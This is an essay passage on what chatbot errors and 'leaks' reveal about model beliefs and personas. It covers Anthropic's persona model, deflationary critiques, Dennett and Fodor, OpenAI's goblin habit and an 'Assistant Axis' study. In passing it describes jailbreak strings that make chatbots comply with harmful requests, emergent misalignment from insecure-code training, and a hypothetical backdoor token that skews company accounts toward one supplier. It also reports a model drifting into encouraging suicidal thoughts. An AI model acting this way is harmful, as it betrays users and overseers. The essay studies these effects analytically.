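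A last difference is that a person's failures come from one body and one history. The person who counted "jack, queen, king" had played cards, and the same history would help to explain her other slips, just as it explains much of what she does on purpose. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that talk of beliefs is justified only when it unifies behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common. Human slips don't undermine such talk, because beliefs still unify so much of the person's other behaviour.

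A language model's nearest equivalent to a shared history is its training, which affects every conversation. Glitch tokens and Gemma's distress both fit that history, and Gemma's distress appeared across several kinds of task. But the same weights run in thousands of separate conversations, most of which have no memory of the others. A description that holds in one conversation can fail in the next for reasons that would hardly affect a person. The student model's fondness for wolves, for example, depended on its system prompt. If a person's tastes varied that much between work and home, some experience would probably explain the difference, and we could ask her about it.

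## What the leaks are taken to show about characters and agents

Researchers who agree about how a leak works can still disagree about what it shows. When a chatbot says that "strawberry" has two r's, Anthropic sees a character whose writer doesn't know the answer, while sceptics see a text predictor with no one behind it. A reader of Dennett or Fodor might see an ordinary exception to a useful generalisation. All of them can accept that tokenisation hides letters from the model, so this error can't decide between these views, but they lead us to expect different things in other cases.

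### A character and its author

In its persona selection model, Anthropic separates the Assistant, a character, from the language model that generates its text. Anthropic expects an AI assistant to behave roughly as some person or fictional character might, and accepts that behaviour far outside that range would be evidence against its view. Saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 looks like such behaviour, so Anthropic has to explain why this error isn't evidence against its view.

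Anthropic's explanation uses a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may want the character to be right but not know the boiling point. Or the digits may have nothing to do with the character, for example if they are a coded message to readers. Anthropic counts only the last case as evidence against its model, because in the first two the author is still trying to portray someone. It thinks chatbots miscount the r's in "strawberry" because the underlying language model lacks the correct count, as in the second case.

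Contradictory answers are harder to explain this way. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its hidden reasoning that the sum was correct, but told the user it was incorrect, then reversed itself and apologised. Anthropic attributes this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes/no questions about simple arithmetic. Its best guess is that the model has two conflicting ideas about the Assistant, that the character knows arithmetic and that it says "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. An actor given inconsistent stage directions might be similarly unconvincing.

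Anthropic also discusses strings of brackets and unrelated words, found by automated search, that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. It doubts that the model expects the Assistant to be more obliging when a request contains such a string. The search looks for strings that make the reply start with something like "Sure", and a reply that starts that way will probably comply. Anthropic compares the effect to changing a character's behaviour by intoxicating the story's author.

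This explanation fits strings chosen for their effect on the opening words better than it fits glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues chose their tokens for failures such as miscopying, but the same tokens also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. An intoxicated author could explain that too, since the model may have misread the request, but the explanation then amounts to little more than saying that something went wrong in the software.

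### Explaining either outcome

A reader made a broader objection in the comments under Anthropic's post. Much of the evidence for the theory comes from surprising effects of training. For example, models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests sometimes say, in unrelated conversations, that they want to harm humans. Anthropic's explanation is that training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and malicious people are more likely than helpful ones to plant security holes. The reader argued that the theory would have fitted equally well if the models had stayed friendly, since most people who write insecure code are badly trained but mean no harm. The reader wanted to see surprising results predicted in advance.

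One of the post's writers replied that the training examples didn't look like honest mistakes. He estimated that about a sixth of them added an unrequested command giving every user full access to a file. He also pointed to models that were trained to use outdated bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. People of that century surely used the old names more than people do today, so he didn't see how he could have claimed the opposite result as a success. The reader conceded that the bird result was harder to explain away.

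They also disagreed about base rates. The reader thought careless programmers so common that malice should remain unlikely even after the training. The writer replied that what matters is whether malice becomes more likely than it was before. A calculation with invented numbers shows that both can be right. Multiply each kind of character's share before training by its chance of writing the code, then rescale the results to add up to 100%:

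| Kind of character | Share before training | Chance of writing the insecure code | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 14.0% |
| Careless | 30% | 10% | 84.1% |
| Competent and honest | 69% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

Malice becomes fourteen times as likely, but carelessness remains the more likely explanation. If malicious characters wrote such code only 5% of the time, their share would rise to just 1.6%, and the theory would predict almost no change. The theory therefore makes a firm prediction only after someone estimates these numbers, and it would be much more convincing if they did so before training. The bird names are close to an exception, because almost any reasonable estimate leads to the same conclusion.

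### Which leak would count against it?

The theory can explain errors even more easily than training effects, because the author may want the character to be wrong or may be unable to do better. Anyone testing the theory would have to decide in advance which explanation applies. If the model miscounts letters because it doesn't know the answer, no character it writes should do better. To check this, an experimenter could turn reasoning off and have the same model write a spelling champion's answers in a story, using the same words and the same short format. If the champion counted correctly where the Assistant failed, that would rule out ignorance. Explaining the failure by saying that the author wanted the Assistant to fail would then rescue the theory after the fact rather than confirm a prediction it had made.

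Anthropic's explanation of the arithmetic reversal is also testable. If the model says "No" because it suspects a trick, then telling it that the question is sincere should reduce the contradictions more than an irrelevant sentence of the same length does.

The coded message, an error that serves some purpose the Assistant doesn't have, would be the most serious finding. Suppose a model made arithmetic mistakes in company accounts only when a certain harmless-looking token was present, and the mistakes always favoured the same supplier. Poor arithmetic alone would not explain that pattern. The lists of numbers from the wolf-loving teacher model resemble this case in that the digits carried information unrelated to the task. But the teacher's instructions supplied the preference, and the digits were a side effect, with nothing to suggest that they served any purpose.

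Anthropic describes a milder possibility, in which a model trained to hold users' attention learns to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. None of the characters would want to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would behave as if it did. If an observer could predict the switches from signs of boredom, and not from anything in the conversation that would change a person's manner, that would be a leak the Assistant's traits could not explain. Anthropic could keep its account, which leaves open whether the Assistant explains everything, but the leak would show that the Assistant does not.

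### The deflationary reading

On the deflationary reading, leaks show that a language model predicts text and has no beliefs or character. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) criticise this view in *Deflating Deflationism*, but they also set out the argument for it. On that argument, a system with some ability should succeed at any task for which the ability is enough. When it fails at one, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should become less confident that the system has it. The paper compares such a system to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would begin to suspect that the student had cheated or memorised recycled questions.

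Among the sceptics they cite, the psychologist Tomer Ullman makes the argument most relevant to leaks. His 2023 paper *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* starts from a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly said that the person would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still said that the person would believe it contained chocolate. He argued that such failures should outweigh a good average score. His argument is reasonable for a test that appears in many textbooks, because a model can pass the usual version by imitating the usual answer.

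How much a failure should lower our confidence depends on how likely it would be if the system did have the ability:

odds after the failure = odds before × P(failure if able) / P(failure if not able)

Suppose we start with even odds that a model can count letters, and it then miscounts the letters in "strawberry". Someone who could count perfectly but received words as code numbers might still fail 80% of the time, against 90% for someone who couldn't count, so the error would lower our confidence that the model can count only from 50% to 47%. Suppose we also start with even odds that the model understands beliefs. If a system that understood beliefs would fail the transparent-bag question 10% of the time and one that didn't would fail 90% of the time, a failure would lower our confidence to 10%. These figures are invented, but they show why Grzankowski and colleagues treat the "strawberry"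 error as closer to a problem of perception than of thought, while still accepting that failures can be informative.

Tokenization doesn't explain every leak, however. Layout changed Llama's answer about 9.8 and 9.11, and wording changed GPT-3.5's answers about politics. The relevant information reached the model in both cases, so these leaks are better evidence for the deflationary reading than letter-counting errors are. But they count only against particular ascriptions, such as a settled opinion on taxation, not against all ascriptions of belief.

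Grzankowski and colleagues describe another deflationary strategy, which attributes behaviour that looks intelligent to some other cause. Leaks seem to supply such causes, since each can be explained without mentioning beliefs. But the tokenizer explains only the miscounted letters, and a sceptic who doubts that a model knows about strawberries needs another explanation of its correct answers. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that users may provisionally credit chatbots with knowledge, beliefs and desires, which they think can be understood in undemanding terms, but should be much more careful about conscious experience.

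### Patterns with exceptions

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a way to judge how many errors a description can contain and still capture a real pattern. He discusses pictures made by the same rule, which prints black squares separated by white ones, with a different amount of random noise in each. He calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot, even if the description gets some dots wrong.

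Listing every dot in a 900-dot picture takes 900 bits. If a fraction q of the dots break the pattern, recording which ones takes about 900 × H(q) bits, where H is the entropy that also appears in the measure of a leak. Describing the squares takes a few more bits.

| Dots that break the pattern | Bits needed to record the exceptions | Saving over the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 92% |
| 10% | 422 | 53% |
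| 25% | 730 | 19% |
| 50% | 900 | None |

A description can therefore be wrong a quarter of the time and still pick out a real pattern, though a fairly weak one. "A helpful assistant" easily passes this test for most chatbots. Unlike Dennett's noise, leaks aren't random. Anyone who knows which tokens are faulty can predict many of the exceptions, so adding that fact improves the description. The measure of a leak is the number of bits per reply that this addition would save.

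In the same paper Dennett discusses the Game of Life, in which a fixed rule switches the cells of a grid on and off. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and an observer can predict where one will go without calculating the state of each cell. If stray debris gets in the way, the prediction fails and the observer has to return to the cells to find out what happens, but nobody concludes from this that there was never a glider.

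Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) reaches a similar result for scientific laws. Gresham's law is that bad money drives out good, and it applies to coins, banknotes and strings of shells, which have nothing physical in common. Because such different things can serve as money, we should expect the law to fail in some physical cases, and only a lower-level science can explain those exceptions. Glitch tokens fit this account well. The generalization that an assistant will repeat a word when asked holds for many thousands of tokens, but it fails for a few whose embeddings are nearly untrained.

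Fodor's argument sets no limit on how many exceptions a law can have. Someone could keep any law by blaming every failure on the level below, which was the complaint against Anthropic's intoxicated author. Dennett's standard is stricter, because each exception makes the description longer, until it is no shorter than a full record of the behaviour. But he has to accept that two people may describe the same behaviour by different patterns, each with its own exceptions, with no further fact to decide between them. Fodor, like Stich, treats beliefs as inner causes of behaviour, so for him there would be such a fact. The agent and character descriptions of a chatbot could both be real patterns in Dennett's sense, and only Fodor's view would require researchers to find either of them inside the model.

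### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that tests the character description over several generations of models. From GPT-5.1 onwards, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors more and more often. After the launch of GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated in replies to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per reply in the rest of its output.

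The character description easily accounts for this much, because a playful nerd might well talk about goblins. But it doesn't predict goblins rather than, say, dragons or robots, and it doesn't explain why the habit also grew in replies where nobody had asked for the nerd character.

But the habit did grow there. OpenAI had rewarded the Nerdy style in training, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. Developers also reuse a model's own outputs as training examples, so the model could learn to imitate a word that the reward had made common. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5, which never had it, still used the words more than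 GPT-5.4 because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

The equal proportional increases suggest that training made the word more likely everywhere, whichever character the model was playing. Adding c to the score of a rare token multiplies its probability by about eᶜ in any context. If c is 0.7, a word that appears in 1 in 100 Nerdy replies and 1 in 7,800 other replies doubles in both, to 2 in 100 and 2 in 7,800. This is an inference from the published rates, and OpenAI's account doesn't discuss scores.

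Anthropic's model would suggest instead that the reward turned the Assistant into a character who talks about goblins. In that case, other parts of the character, such as a passion for philosophy, should have spread too. Some evidence points this way, since users found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar and OpenAI also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Measuring the other Nerdy traits in ordinary replies would show whether a personality or a vocabulary had spread. Either way, "this chatbot likes goblins" accurately described a trait and predicted later replies. Only the training history explains why the chatbot had that trait, or why GPT-5.5 kept it after the Nerdy personality was gone.

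Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how such habits spread. They trained 120 versions of two small models, each under one of 15 system prompts, to acquire one of four habits, which included always mentioning goblins. They then measured how closely each habit stuck to its own prompt:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

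Before the training, they had also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. Habits learned under prompts that moved it further were narrower, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. The shift in activity therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the first model and a third in the second. Because they measured the shift first, this is closer to the kind of prediction that Anthropic's critic had asked for.

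Given these results, a habit learned under a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should have stayed confined to it. Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests why it might not have. When they trained a model on goblins with no system prompt and then again under a particular one, the narrowness was only 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the earlier training. Reusing Nerdy outputs in general training could have a similar effect. The experiment makes this explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because it used small models that learned from examples, whereas OpenAI's learned from rewards.

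How far a trained persona spreads also depends on facts that no description of the persona contains. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate at which a model shows a trained persona in familiar settings often predicts the rate in unfamiliar ones, but that this relationship depends on which layers developers train. An unsafe persona spread more steeply when they trained only early layers than when they trained only deeper ones.

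### Measuring whether a model is in character

All of these readings would be easier to test with a way of telling whether a model is in character that doesn't depend on judging its words. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, propose one. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle to hive. Each role answered 240 questions under five different prompts, which gave 1,200 replies. Another model checked which replies really took on the role, and the researchers averaged the internal activity over those. They did the same for the models' ordinary replies, and defined the axis a as

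a = average activity as the Assistant − average activity across the roles

The position of a reply is h · a / |a|, where h is the model's average internal activity over the reply. A higher value means that this activity is more like the Assistant's.

Lu and colleagues found nearly the same direction when they looked for the main way in which the roles differed, using a method that was given no information about the Assistant. Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 across all the roles, the ordinary Assistant was 0.03 from the end of this direction, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end of the other main directions. Gemma's base model had almost the same directions, which suggests that post-training placed the Assistant among characters the model had already learned.

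Pushing a model's activity away from the Assistant end of the axis made it more willing to claim to be someone else, and pushing further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Models also drifted away from that end without being pushed, in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the models' own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and keeping its activity within the normal range on the axis reduced the harm.

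Anthropic's treatment of errors predicts that a model's position on the axis should stay normal when it miscounts letters or contradicts itself about 3 + 5, because it is still writing the Assistant's part. Its position should fall when it stops repeating a word and produces somebody's web page instead. If the position also fell during ordinary mistakes, that would count against attributing them to a limited author. The axis is also a problem for the deflationary reading, since it shows that the software represents something like which character is speaking. A sceptic could reply that it represents only a style of writing, but changing a model's position alters whether the model encourages suicide, which is more than style.

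The axis is a limited test. The role directions account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity during ordinary chats, so a reply can go wrong in many ways without moving along the axis. The axis also measures resemblance to the Assistant rather than whether the Assistant's goals produced the reply. An author who hid a coded message in an otherwise typical answer could score as fully in character, and so could a chatbot that gave sensible spreadsheet advice but compared the errors to goblins.
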